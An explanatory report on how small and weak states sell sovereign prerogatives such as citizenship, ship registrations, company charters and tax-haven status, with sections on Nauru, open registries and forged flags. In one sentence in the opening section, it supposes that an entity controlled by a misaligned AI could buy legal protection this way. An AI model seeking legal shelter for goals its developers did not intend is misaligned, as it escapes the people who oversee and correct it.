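# How Weak and Small States Sell Sovereign Rights to Outsiders

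## What does a state sell when it sells a sovereign right?

Some governments earn money by letting outsiders use powers that only a state, or a territory that other states recognise, can exercise. A shipowner in one country pays another country for the right to fly its flag. An investor buys a passport from an island he may never visit. In each case the government sells the use of a sovereign prerogative, which is a power, such as granting nationality, registering ships or chartering companies, that no private firm holds on its own authority. The political economist Ronen Palan named the practice in the title of *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* (2002). By 2025 at least nineteen countries had a legal basis for naturalising people who invest or donate a set amount, according to Africa Is Country's *Paying for citizenship* (2025).

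Most of the important questions about this trade are ones a careful buyer would ask: what the purchase allows, how often it fails, and what other states can do about it. A purchase can fail because a port turns the ship away, a bank refuses the customer or the next government cancels the deal. A newer question is whether the buyer has to be a human or a company that humans run. An entity controlled by an AI system might try to buy legal protection in the same way. This would be most worrying if the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers and users did not intend.

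### Statehood, recognition and jurisdiction

The standard definition of a state comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933). Article 1 lists four qualifications: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only sixteen states, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty by May 2016, but lawyers still start from this list, as the textbook chapter *International legal persons* does.

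None of the four qualifications concerns size or wealth. Article 4 also makes states legally equal, with rights that depend on their existence and not on their power to enforce them. Small states would have very little to sell without this rule, which lets a state of twelve thousand people grant citizenship as validly as a state of a billion.

Recognition is the act by which one state accepts another as a state, with the rights and duties of statehood under international law. Lawyers disagree about whether recognition helps make an entity a state, as the constitutive theory holds, or only acknowledges that it already meets the criteria. Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention adopts the second view, known as the declaratory theory. The dispute has limited practical importance for someone buying a right, because even if the declaratory theory is correct, the buyer needs foreign officials to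 act on the grant, and those officials generally follow their own governments' decisions on recognition.

Valente's *Somaliland's New Moment* reports that Somaliland has held its own elections, issued its own money and kept its own security forces since it broke away from Somalia in 1991. It looks like a state by the Montevideo list, yet no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Israel was still the only one when its first ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa, the capital (Africanews, *Israel's first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland*, 2026). Somalia still claims the territory. Wider recognition would open the way to UN membership and better economic prospects, according to The Standard's *Why Israel's recognition of Somaliland is about political alliances, not legal principles*. Somaliland's parliament could pass a ship-registration law, but the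 flag would probably do little for an owner whose ships call at ports in countries that regard Somaliland as part of Somalia.

Recognition can also look less permanent in practice than in the treaty, where Article 6 makes it irrevocable. Somaliland's leaders worried that Israel's attitude might worsen after the 2026 Israeli elections. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't* that Israel had promised nothing would change.

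The remaining concept is jurisdiction, the authority to make law and apply it. Under Article 9 of the Convention, a state's jurisdiction covers everyone who lives on its territory, both nationals and foreigners. Some of that authority also has effect abroad. A ship on the high seas is under the law of the state whose flag it flies, and a company formed in one country can usually own property and sue in another. Citizenship is especially portable. Africa Is a Country points out that a doctor who emigrates may lose her licence to practise but keeps her citizenship. A small state can export the rights that have effect abroad. In a special legal zone, by contrast, the buyer comes to the territory and the government changes the law that applies there.

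### Recognition without control

A government can hold all these powers on paper and still govern badly. The political scientist Stephen Krasner supplied the vocabulary for this. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four things that people mean by sovereignty:

- International legal sovereignty is recognition: other states treat the territory as independent and able to make agreements.
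- Vattelian sovereignty, which Krasner named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authorities from a state's internal affairs.
- Domestic sovereignty is the authority of a government at home, together with its ability to regulate what people there do.
- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border.

Krasner called sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, kept its international legal sovereignty through the 1990s while its government lacked effective authority at home. During the Cold War, eastern European states had international recognition but little autonomy, because the Soviet Union was so deeply involved in their institutions.

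Krasner (2013), in *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again*, estimated that a quarter to a third of generally recognised states lack either effective domestic sovereignty or autonomy. He attributed the large number of poorly governed states mainly to decolonisation. The departing powers still had interests in their former colonies and needed local governments to sign agreements with, so they recognised the new states without asking whether those governments controlled their territory.

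A state that governs poorly can still hold rights worth buying. It can register ships and companies with a law, an office and a stamp, even if it cannot collect taxes in every province. Foreign officials who inspect the documents usually check which state issued them and seldom ask how well it governs. Control matters more when the buyer has to use the right inside the seller's territory. An investor who buys special laws for a zone depends on the government to keep order around the zone and keep its promise for decades.

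A government can also gain acceptance without recognition. Krasner noted that only about twenty UN members then recognised the government in Taipei, and that they recognised it as the government of China. Taiwan nevertheless had a globalised economy and a per capita income above $20,000. The United States had ended formal recognition and then created substitute arrangements, including an institute that functions as an embassy. So a powerful partner can honour the acts of an authority it does not recognise. But each such arrangement has to be set up individually, while a recognised state gets most of the same treatment by default.

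Krasner's categories also separate two kinds of sale that talk of "selling sovereignty" tends to blur. A government that sells a passport uses its authority without giving any up, while one that lets a company administer a zone gives some away and so reduces its Vattelian sovereignty. Krasner described bargains of the second kind as contracting, in which rulers accept limits on their own state's autonomy on condition that the other side honours its part. Most of his examples are treaties between states, but he also cites bondholders' committees, private outsiders that regulated financial activities in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century.

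### The four parties to a sale

A typical sale involves four parties. The government holds the power and passes the law that allows the sale. A private firm often runs the scheme by finding customers, handling applications and sometimes keeping the register, perhaps from an office in another country. The buyer pays for the right. Third parties, such as port inspectors, border officers, banks and foreign courts, are not part of the agreement and usually receive nothing from it. Most of the right's value comes from their acceptance, meaning their willingness to honour it.

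Private firms can help shape the sale of a sovereign right, as well as carry it out under contract. *Marketizing sovereign prerogatives* (Surak 2021), a sociological study of citizenship by investment, the grant of nationality in return for a payment or investment, shows that migration-service companies turned murky, discretionary grants of citizenship in peripheral countries into formal programmes. In doing so, they were addressing a problem of trust. Buyers and foreign governments have reason to doubt a state that both writes the rules of this market and is the only producer of the good, because it has an obvious conflict of interest. Surak identifies two remedies. A government can divide the work of issuing citizenship among several bodies, and it can hand part of the supervision to outsiders.

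But no firm can replace the government, because the state must approve every grant of citizenship, no matter how many agents are involved. For that reason, Africa Is a Country finds that no legal second-hand market can exist. A naturalised citizen cannot sell his nationality to a stranger the way a shareholder can sell shares.

The buyer therefore depends on the seller long after paying. Grenada closed an early citizenship scheme in 2001 under pressure from the United States, then refused to recognise the buyers as citizens. Africa Is a Country compares this to a government defaulting on its debt. Formal programmes protect buyers better, because a state that has naturalised someone through a long procedure with outside oversight needs another legal procedure to revoke the citizenship.

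A state that sells a sovereign right cannot easily make other states honor it. When a small state advertises a passport with visa-free travel, the destination countries grant the visa waivers, and each can withdraw its own. The seller therefore cannot guarantee that the passport will still allow visa-free travel in five years.

### Lawful sales, corrupt sales and forged rights

Newspapers often fail to distinguish between lawful sales, corrupt sales and forged rights. In a lawful sale, the state's own law permits the grant, an authorised official makes it, and the payment goes where the law directs. In a corrupt sale, an official with the authority to grant the right does so in return for a private payment, or grants it to someone the law excludes. A forged right is one that nobody with the authority to grant it ever granted.

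These differences affect how the purchase fails. Anyone who checks a forged right with the named state should discover the forgery immediately. The maritime version is the false flag, a claim to a ship registration that the named state never issued or has ended. Stefano Černetić, an Italian citizen who styled himself Prince of Montenegro and Macedonia, granted honours with no state behind them. Africa Is a Country recounts that he "knighted" the actress Pamela Anderson before police discovered that he was only posing as a head of state. A corruptly sold passport is more durable because its number is in the official register and the issuing office will confirm it, but its holder is at risk if a new minister or a court later reviews the file.

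A sale of citizenship can be legal but disreputable. Tadamasa Goto, whom an essay in Africa Is a Country describes as a Japanese mob boss, became a Cambodian citizen after making a sizable donation. The essay treats the grant as ethically questionable but entirely legal. Discretionary grants are the hardest to classify, because if the law lets a minister naturalise anyone he likes, the only difference between a lawful sale and a corrupt one may be who received the money.

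### The rights on sale

The table lists the main rights that governments sell or trade. Legal-tender status fits least well because a government that adopts a private currency may have no single buyer, but the power to grant that status belongs to the state as much as the other powers do.

| Right | Buyer | What it permits | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship registration | Shipowners | Sailing under the state's flag and law | Ports, insurers, navies |
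| Company charter | Businesses and individuals, often through agents | Owning assets, signing contracts and suing as a separate legal person | Banks, courts, foreign registries |
| Citizenship | Wealthy individuals | Holding a passport; living in the country; travelling on its visa terms | Border authorities, banks |
| Country-code domain (a two-letter internet ending, such as .ai) | Website owners | Using a web address with that ending | The body that coordinates internet names |
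| Satellite filing (a request for orbits and radio frequencies) | Satellite operators | Claiming a place in the queue for those orbits and frequencies | The International Telecommunication Union, other governments |
| Special law for a zone | Developers and investors | Running an area under separate rules | National courts, later governments, arbitration tribunals |
| Legal-tender status | Promoters and holders of a currency | Paying debts in that currency | Shops, banks, foreign lenders |
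| Diplomatic recognition and votes | Other governments, territories that seek statehood | Opening embassies, signing treaties, winning ballots | Other states, international organisations |

### Who the sellers are

Not every seller is a sovereign state. Anguilla, which earns money from the .ai ending, is a British overseas territory. Anguilla would fail the fourth Montevideo test because Britain handles its foreign relations, but it makes much of its own law and holds its own internet code. Dainoff, in *Outlaw Heaven*, prefers to call tax havens "jurisdictions" because not all of them are sovereign states. Such territories are more than a marginal part of the tax haven business. Palan counts havens based in the United Kingdom or its former empire as one of three main groups.

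Small sellers can be well run. Dainoff argues that tax havens tend to be well governed, stable and relatively wealthy, and that these qualities attract international banks. "Weak" and "small" describe different sellers, and they may well attract different buyers. A customer who wants a trust to last for decades needs courts that work, while a shipowner who wants to avoid inspections may prefer a government with few inspectors. Large states sell too. According to Africa Is a Country, Turkey now accounts for around half of all investor naturalisations worldwide.

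Small states that sell sovereign rights have small budgets, so a single payment can matter much more to them than to a large state. Suppose a foreign company offers $20 million a year for the same right to two hypothetical states. If the first has an annual budget of $200 million, the payment equals 10% of it. If the second has a budget of $200 billion, the payment equals 0.01%, and the state would need a thousand such deals to raise the same share.

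## Why do governments sell, and which ones do?

A small budget explains why a government would welcome money from selling sovereign rights, but not how foreigners became able to use a country's flag or company charter without moving there, or why many of the poorest states sell so little. Most research on both questions concerns tax havens, jurisdictions that combine low taxes with secrecy and easy registration for companies whose real business is elsewhere.

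### How legal location came apart from physical location

States kept their legal systems separate while the world market was becoming more integrated, and Palan's argument in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* starts from this contradiction. *Sovereign Ventures?* (Ylönen 2006), a master's thesis that builds on Palan's work, traces how law became territorial. In medieval Europe, people in the same territory could live under different rules depending on birth, residence and status. By the nineteenth century, each state claimed exclusive legal authority inside its own borders.

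A company that raised money in one country, owned land in a second and held its board meetings in a third fitted this system badly, because it was unclear which state could tax it. Jurists and policymakers responded by giving such a company a legal location, which could differ from where its workers and assets were. Dainoff describes two British tax cases that show how this worked. In 1876 a court ruled that Calcutta Jute Mills resided, for tax purposes, wherever its "central management and control" was. In 1929 the Egyptian Delta Land and Investment Company, which had been set up in London but had moved its headquarters abroad, won a ruling that it owed no British tax, so a company could now be set up in Britain without being taxed there.

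The last step was to charge foreigners for a legal location. If a company's location in law depends on a registration or on where its directors meet, a government can write rules that let foreigners acquire one cheaply, and collect a fee. In Ylönen's summary of Palan, the right to make law became a tradable asset. Palan's *History of tax havens* dates the strategy to the late nineteenth century at the earliest and describes it as developing piece by piece in different places, often for reasons that had little to do with its eventual use.

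### Did high taxes create the trade?

A more familiar explanation is that governments raised taxes and tightened regulation in the twentieth century, and people with money paid to escape. Palan argues that the post-war growth of taxation and regulation had little to do with how the trade began. *The Market for Tax Havens*, a working paper by Laffitte (2024), offers the best statistical test of Palan's claim, and the results go against it.

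Laffitte recorded when each of 48 havens passed its first offshore law and when it revised its rules, using mainly guidebooks written by tax lawyers. He then estimated the demand facing each haven as the average level of tax abroad, giving more weight to large and nearby countries. In leaked records of more than 800,000 offshore entities, he found that a haven twice as far away gets about half the business.

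Taxes abroad might rise for reasons that also affect the haven directly. To reduce this problem, Laffitte used only the tax changes he could predict from shifts in foreign countries' level of democracy and their leaders' ideology. On this measure, a one-standard-deviation rise in demand made a very small country 97% more likely to become a haven. The effect was smaller for larger countries and disappeared by the 25th percentile of country size.

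A weaker form of Palan's account could still be right. Legal location had to be separable from physical location before anyone could buy it, and Laffitte's data are more useful for explaining which countries entered the business and when. But taxes abroad seem to matter more than Palan allowed.

Laffitte's method also has a weak point, because a change of regime might frighten wealthy people for reasons besides tax, as decolonisation did. Past & Present's *How decolonisation helped create tax havens* describes how Europeans moved assets out of Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria as those countries approached independence. French and Swiss bankers helped them send much of the money to Switzerland instead of France. Kenya and Rhodesia were important sources of similar flows out of the British Empire. These customers wanted low taxes, but they were also afraid of losing property under a new government.

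Demand explains a country's first offshore law much better than its later ones. Laffitte found that once a country was in the business, competition drove further changes. British decolonisation increased the number of rival havens, and the existing ones updated their laws, often by adopting whatever their neighbours had just introduced. Some Pacific havens in the 1980s copied other countries' offshore laws word for word, so a government with few lawyers could enter the market fairly cheaply.

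### Poor, small and well governed

In *Why Is Elvis on Burkina Faso Postage Stamps?* (2008), the economist Joel Slemrod examined several products of this trade, which he ranged from benign to malign: postage stamps aimed at foreign collectors, tax havens and money laundering. Stamps are a clear example of a sovereign right with commercial value, since, as Slemrod wrote, "I could issue stamps, but no one would buy them." According to Salon's *Elvis lives! (On Burkina Faso postage stamps)* (2007), an earlier draft of the paper counted 44 countries that engaged in what Slemrod called "stamp pandering". A foreign agency typically designs, produces and markets the stamps, most of which never reach the country whose name they carry.

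Slemrod built a simple model of the decision to sell and tested which national characteristics predicted each activity. Poorer and smaller countries were more likely to issue collectors' stamps and to be tax havens. Among countries with similar incomes, those that relied more on agriculture were also more likely to sell stamps, plausibly because farm income is hard to tax. He concluded that these sales become attractive when other revenue is hard to raise. He found less support for the idea that sanctions or damage to a country's integrity deter governments from selling.

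Small countries have more reason than large ones to become havens. An offshore sector draws workers and money away from the rest of the economy, and the Cayman Islands had little other economic activity to lose. A large economy would lose far more but collect about the same fees, since offshore customers rarely produce anything in the country.

Slemrod also found that better-governed countries were more likely to sell stamps and to be tax havens. This supports the main result of Dharmapala and Hines (2009), in *Which countries become tax havens?*. They started from an established list of 41 havens, 33 of which had usable governance data. For each country they averaged five measures of governance: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption. Each measure has a world average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Havens averaged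 0.73 and other countries −0.13.

To separate governance from wealth, size and geography, Dharmapala and Hines estimated a probit model, which turns a weighted sum of a country's characteristics into a probability:

P(tax haven) = Φ(0.668 × governance − 0.354 × log population + other terms)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the other terms include income, distance from major capital exporters and region. The governance coefficient has a standard error of 0.275, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient barely changes when the sample includes only UN members, and it rises to 0.746 without African countries.

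Among places with fewer than one million people, the coefficient on governance is 0.908. An average place in this group has a 26% chance of being a haven if its governance is at Brazil's level, and a 61% chance if it is at Portugal's, which is one standard deviation higher. This is a very large difference, but the sample contains only 56 places and the estimate is borderline significant.

The two studies disagree somewhat about income. Slemrod found that being a haven was more attractive to poorer countries. Dharmapala and Hines found that havens had about twice the average income per head of other countries, but that income had no significant effect once they controlled for governance and the other factors. The income evidence is hard to interpret partly because being a haven can itself make a country rich, so a country that was poor when it started selling may look wealthy in data from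 forty years later.

The same problem affects governance. Dharmapala and Hines could not establish whether good government creates havens or havens pay for good government, because the list of havens had hardly changed since the early 1980s. Bureaucratic efficiency in the early 1980s also predicted haven status in 2004, but that test covered only 66 countries. They left Liberia out of the regressions. It had been a tax haven long before civil war wrecked its government, and its very low score made it a statistical outlier. The omission is defensible in a study of tax havens but awkward for an account of the wider trade in sovereign rights, because Liberia is also one of the best-known sellers of ship registrations.

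### What the buyer needs from the seller

Dharmapala and Hines think that governance matters because low taxes are worth little in a country that investors distrust. They tested this with data on the assets American firms held abroad. In the better-governed half of their sample, a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with roughly 6% less American investment. In the other half, tax rates had no detectable effect. A badly governed state that cut its taxes would probably lose revenue and attract little investment.

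This reasoning should apply most strongly to sales that leave the buyer exposed for a long time, such as a trust meant to last for decades. A money launderer, by contrast, may need officials to ignore a transfer for only a few weeks. Slemrod found no association between governance and money laundering after controlling for other factors, which fits this pattern.

Stamps are harder to explain. Better-governed countries were more likely to issue stamps for collectors, even though a collector who has bought a stamp no longer needs the issuing country's courts. Slemrod suggests that governance also measures a government's ability to do things that benefit its people, including spotting an opportunity and acting on it. That may help to explain why more of the very poorest states don't sell, since a desperate government has a reason to sell but still needs some competence to organise the sale.

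A seller can also rely on another state's reputation. Dainoff recounts that after voters in the Bahamas ended white minority rule in 1967, offshore bankers began looking for somewhere else to go. Jamaica was the more developed candidate, with a growing economy and a bauxite industry. Not long before, the Cayman Islands had had only one bank, one paved road in the capital and no telephone system. But Jamaica had become independent in 1962 and seemed determined to run its own economy, while the Caymans had chosen to remain a British colony. The money went to the Caymans, where customers got British common law and a local legislature willing to pass the laws that bankers suggested.

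### Who gains and who pays

Defenders of the trade appeal to self-determination and income. A small island with no minerals and a tiny workforce has few ways to make a living, but the power to write laws is one asset it certainly has. *Democracy, Sovereignty and Tax Competition* (2009) notes that many havens joined together to resist the campaign against "harmful tax competition" by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The havens understandably objected to rules drawn up largely by their richer competitors.

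The income gains from becoming a tax haven appear to be real. Laffitte compared new havens with similar countries that had not become havens and estimated that the havens' GDP per head grew 3.4 percentage points a year faster over ten years. Their economies also shifted away from agriculture, which suggests that the gain was more than an accounting effect. In the Cayman Islands, the offshore sector supplied 33% of tax revenue in 2020. A trust there pays $500 to register and $500 a year after that.

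Laffitte found that countries close to havens did not, on average, collect significantly less tax overall, but they shifted the burden from capital to labour, because workers are less able to move their income abroad. These estimates suggest that the people who pay for an island's offshore sector are mostly wage earners in other countries, who cannot vote on the island.

Another objection is that these sales may not serve the seller's own citizens. The Transnational Institute (2019), a research and advocacy organisation, describes offshore jurisdictions as running two legal systems, one that taxes and regulates residents and a secretive one for foreign capital. *Troubling tax havens* (Palan and Mangraviti, 2016) argues that the industry serves the lawyers, accountants, bankers and businesses who buy legal protection more than it serves the havens. In an extreme case from Dainoff's history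 of the Bahamas, the gangster Meyer Lansky paid the finance minister, Stafford Sands, a $1.8 million bribe, and stricter bank secrecy followed. A rise in average income does not show whether ordinary Bahamians would have agreed to that bargain.

Self-determination is a much better defence when the population has consented. *A Market for Sovereign Control* (2017), by the legal scholars Joseph Blocher and Mitu Gulati, makes a more radical proposal, that a region could move from one country to another for a price if its residents approved. Few of the sales in this report involve anything like a referendum. Dharmapala and Hines's results are also discouraging, because voice and accountability, the measure closest to democracy, was the only one of their five governance measures with no significant link to being a tax haven.

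### Nauru

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres and about 12,000 people, has sold more of these rights than almost any other state. Its wealth first came from phosphate. Foreign companies had mined it since 1906, and the government took over the industry after independence in 1968. For a while the country was rich, and a national trust bought property abroad, including an office tower in Melbourne and apartment towers in Honolulu. By 2000 the deposits were almost exhausted, mining had ruined most of the land, and bad investments and overspending had used up much of the trust.

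In the 1990s Nauru licensed hundreds of offshore banks, many of which had no staff or office on the island. A government with a poor reputation could still sell such licenses, because the customers wanted secrecy and had little need of Nauru's courts. The business shrank after foreign governments imposed sanctions.

Nauru's next large customer was Australia, which paid from 2001 to hold asylum seekers on the island. Australia ended the arrangement in 2008 and revived it in 2012. Unlike a bank licence, this right had only one likely buyer, and Nauru's income from it depended on Australian elections. Nauru has also sold citizenship and switched its diplomatic recognition between Beijing and Taipei.

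Nauru's government had total revenue of about $103 million in 2017, or between $8,000 and $9,000 per resident. Much of it came from the Australian centre and from licences for foreign boats to fish in the country's waters.

Deep-sea mining is a longer-term and less certain source of income. A private company that wants to mine the international seabed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needs a state to sponsor it, and Nauru sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In June 2021 Nauru's president, Lionel Aingimea, invoked a clause that gave the International Seabed Authority, the UN-backed body that regulates this mining, two years to finish its rules. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline. Most of the money Nauru hopes to earn from the sponsorship depends on mining taking place.

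## What does a shipowner get by buying a flag?

A shipowner who buys a flag gets a nationality for the ship. The flag state's rules on crews and safety then apply on board, and foreign governments need a good reason to interfere with the ship at sea. A flag depends on very little that happens inside the country that issues it, so shipowners could keep registering ships in Liberia throughout its civil wars, even though it was a failed state for much of the 1990s.

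### The rules at sea

Most of the relevant law is in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a 1982 treaty. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships and letting them fly its flag. Landlocked states can do this too, and Mongolia does. Critics of open registries often rely on the article's requirement that there "must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship." The treaty doesn't define this link or set a penalty for lacking one.

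The buyer's main benefit comes from Article 92, which requires a ship to sail under one flag only and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. If a Greek owner registers a tanker in Liberia, an American patrol ship that meets it in the middle of the Atlantic would normally need Liberia's consent to board, even if the Americans suspect the tanker of breaking American law.

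Under Article 94, the flag state must in return exercise effective control over its ships in "administrative, technical and social matters", which include seaworthiness, crew training and working conditions. Another government that has clear grounds to think this control is missing can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. But the article does not give the complaining government the power to cancel the ship's registration.

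Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists the exceptions that let a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas, including reasonable suspicion that the ship is engaged in piracy or the slave trade, or has no nationality. A ship without a valid flag therefore lacks the main protection from boarding. After boarding, some governments claim full jurisdiction over a stateless ship, while others think they need a further legal basis to seize it or prosecute the crew.

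A flag protects a ship much less in port, because the ship is inside another country's territory. Local inspectors can board it and hold it until the owner repairs serious defects.

### The *Saiga* and the genuine link

A dispute over an oil tanker, the *Saiga*, required the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to decide how much the genuine link matters. Guinea arrested the ship in October 1997 after it sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. A Cypriot company owned the *Saiga*, a Scottish company managed it, a Swiss company had chartered it, and its officers and crew were Ukrainian. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state, which brought the case against Guinea.

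Guinea argued that the ship had no nationality at the time of the arrest. Its provisional certificate had expired in September, and Saint Vincent did not issue a permanent one until late November. Guinea also argued that it could refuse to recognise the flag because the ship had no genuine link to Saint Vincent.

In *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999), ITLOS rejected both arguments. It found that Guinea had not shown that the registration lapsed between the two certificates, and that Saint Vincent had consistently treated the ship as its own. The judges held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that it does not give other states a test for challenging a registration's validity. Guinea had to pay about $2.1 million in compensation.

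The tribunal's president, Thomas Mensah, voted with the majority despite serious doubts about whether the *Saiga* was registered when Guinea arrested it, according to an ITLOS press release (1999). Judge Joseph Warioba complained in his ITLOS dissent (1999) that some of the majority's reasoning was so vague that the judgment lacked transparency.

The ruling still strongly favors buyers, because an owner with no connection to the flag state can rely on a registration that the state stands behind, even when the paperwork has a gap of more than two months. The owner also benefited from having a government willing to bring the claim, since for the most part only states can sue before this tribunal.

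Attempts to make the link stricter have made little progress. A 1986 UN convention that would have specified the required economic ties never entered into force. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for the safety and security of shipping, describes a July 2005 meeting on the subject. Representatives of several international organisations stressed the need to strengthen flag states' jurisdiction over their ships. This is close to the tribunal's approach, which leaves the buyer's flag in place and puts pressure on the state that sold it.

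### From Panama to Virginia

Open registries began in the 1920s, when American owners moved ships to Panama. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes two early benefits of the Panamanian flag. American-owned ships flying it could serve alcohol to passengers during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American owners also used it to supply European allies, because the US Neutrality Act kept American-flagged ships out of the war zone.

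Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with help from Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. The Marshall Islands, Malta and Cyprus later entered the business. Owners who registered there could usually save on taxes and hire cheaper crews than their own countries' rules allowed. RUSI reports that Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together now account for over 40% of the world's shipping capacity, measured by deadweight tonnage, the weight that ships can carry.

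LISCR, the private company that runs Liberia's registry, has its office in Dulles, Virginia. Shipowners could therefore register a ship or get a certificate without a working ministry in Monrovia, which helps explain how the registry survived the civil wars.

Gabon's registry shows the risks of letting a private company register ships. Intershipping Services LLC, based in the United Arab Emirates, runs it. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state-owned shipping company, Gabon's registry quickly accepted them. Britain and the EU later sanctioned Intershipping. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that some private operators lack the mandate or the capacity to check whether a ship is under sanctions. Operators that earn more by registering more ships also have an incentive not to check carefully.

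The government remains responsible under international law for whatever the company does in its name. But the responsible officials may be thousands of miles from the people who approve the ships, and a ministry with few staff may have trouble checking the company's work.

### Well-run and permissive registries

Before accepting a ship, a well-run registry confirms the ship's identity, checks that the previous registry has removed it, and verifies its insurance and safety certificates. It also tries to find out who really owns the ship, which can be difficult when the owner on paper is a shell company. After registration, it arranges surveys and follows up on defects.

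A permissive registry makes few of these checks, so its flag is poor in many ways, but it is still valid. The registration is lawful, the state will confirm it to anyone who asks, and under the *Saiga* ruling other states can't reject it merely because the owner has no ties to the flag state.

Port inspections are the best evidence that registries open to foreigners need not be permissive about safety. Countries coordinate these inspections under regional agreements, including the Paris agreement for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo agreement for much of Asia and the Pacific. They use the results to put flags on white, grey and black lists, with white the best. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both run open registries, have been on the Paris white list for years, alongside traditional maritime countries such as Norway and Denmark.

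A flag with a good inspection record can also save a shipowner money. Ships under a flag with a poor record can face more inspections or be banned from ports, and owners lose money when their ships sit idle. A registry whose customers trade with Europe and Japan therefore has a strong reason to turn away ships that would damage its record.

That incentive is much weaker for ships that avoid those ports. The lists reflect only inspected ships, and a tanker carrying sanctioned oil may never call at a port with strict inspections. *African ship registries*, an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, suggests that African registries attract such ships partly because port authorities and insurers scrutinize them less. Cameroon's registry grew by 126% in a year, allegedly because it quickly registered high-risk tankers linked to Russia's shadow fleet, the loose group of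 ships that helps Russia evade oil sanctions.

In *Flags of Deceit*, a peer-reviewed 2026 study, Brunila tested whether sanctioned ships had moved to laxer flags. He took 807 ships from a public database of Russian shadow-fleet sanctions, 797 of which had usable flag records, and compared each ship's past flags with its current one. He counted ships with several flags as fractions, so a ship with three past flags and one current flag counted as a third of a move from each past flag. The table gives his totals for seven registries, rounded to whole numbers and excluding ships that returned to a flag they had used before.

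| Registry | Moves in | Moves out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Panama | 157 | 57 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Gabon | 31 | 25 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Malta | 1 | 50 |

Ships have clearly moved away from Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Malta and towards Cameroon and Sierra Leone. Panama is an exception, because it has one of the largest and oldest open registries and yet received more of these ships than any other flag, including Russia's own. But according to RUSI, Panama has also removed more than 650 ships since 2019, and it has announced that it will stop registering tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old.

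Part of the explanation may be that Brunila's data do not date the flag changes. Some ships may have left Liberia long before anyone sanctioned them, and some of the "current" flags may be out of date. The records also come largely from the identification numbers that ships broadcast, which a crew can falsify, so a few of the ships that appear to have moved to weak registries may not be registered anywhere.

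Brunila found much less support for the common claim that the laxest flags get the oldest ships. The average ship in his sample was 21 years old, and age varied little between most flags. But every ship in the sample was under sanctions, so he could not compare these fleets with ordinary ones. His findings do not show that Sierra Leone's tankers are as well maintained as Liberia's.

### Crews and oil spills

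Open registries let owners escape the labour laws of richer countries, which is one reason owners use them and trade unions object to them. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 sets minimum standards that apply under any participating flag, including insurance to support crews whose employer abandons them, but it is hard to get flag states to enforce it.

An IMO committee heard in April 2026 that seafarer abandonment had reached a record, with 409 new cases in 2025. According to LISCR's summary of the meeting, many of the ships lacked the compulsory insurance, and some registries had removed ships from their books while the crews were still stranded. The committee considered that deleting a ship does not end the duties a flag state has already incurred, but this may be little help to a sailor who needs wages and a flight home.

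The figure of 409 covers all flags, so it is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a problem with open registries in particular. Liberia also took this view in a proposal to the same committee, which suggested focusing on "Flags of Non-Compliance" rather than on the distinction between open and national registries. Liberia has a business interest in that argument, but the port inspection results partly support it.

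A registry's failures can also harm people who live on the coast. A tanker needs insurance against oil spills, and the registry is supposed to check that the policy is real. RUSI describes Ro Marine, a sham insurer based in Norway that issued insurance documents to tankers without the money to cover claims. If one of those tankers had spilled its cargo, the nearest coastal state might have had to pay for the clean-up. Even an honest owner with a valid flag could end up with worthless insurance.

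### Forged flags

A shipowner with a false flag has forged documents but no registration. The forger may copy the papers of a real registry or invent a registry for a country that doesn't have one.

Several ships have claimed the flag of Eswatini, a landlocked country in southern Africa that has no ship registry and is not an IMO member. In 2024 the IMO found that all of these claims were false. Malawi told the IMO that it does not offer flags to international shipping after eight recorded cases of misuse. *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in 2025 a shadowy operator promoted a registry for Matthew Island, an uninhabited island east of New Caledonia.

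The maritime data firm Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries, according to The Maritime Executive. The forgers most recently began using the names of Syria and Myanmar, neither of which runs an international registry. The Netherlands Antilles, a Caribbean territory that was dissolved in 2010, was one of the four most common false flags among tankers in early 2026. Recorded Future's *Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified more than 36 sham websites, some posing as registries and others as the bodies that certify ships and crews.

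A forgery is especially hard to spot when the named country also runs a real registry that accepts almost anyone. On the IMO's list of false flags, 83 ships claimed the Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean, more than any other country. RUSI also includes the Comoros among the smaller registries that serve the shadow fleet. A port official who sees a Comorian flag on an old tanker can't tell from the flag alone whether the ship has a real registration from a lax registry or none.

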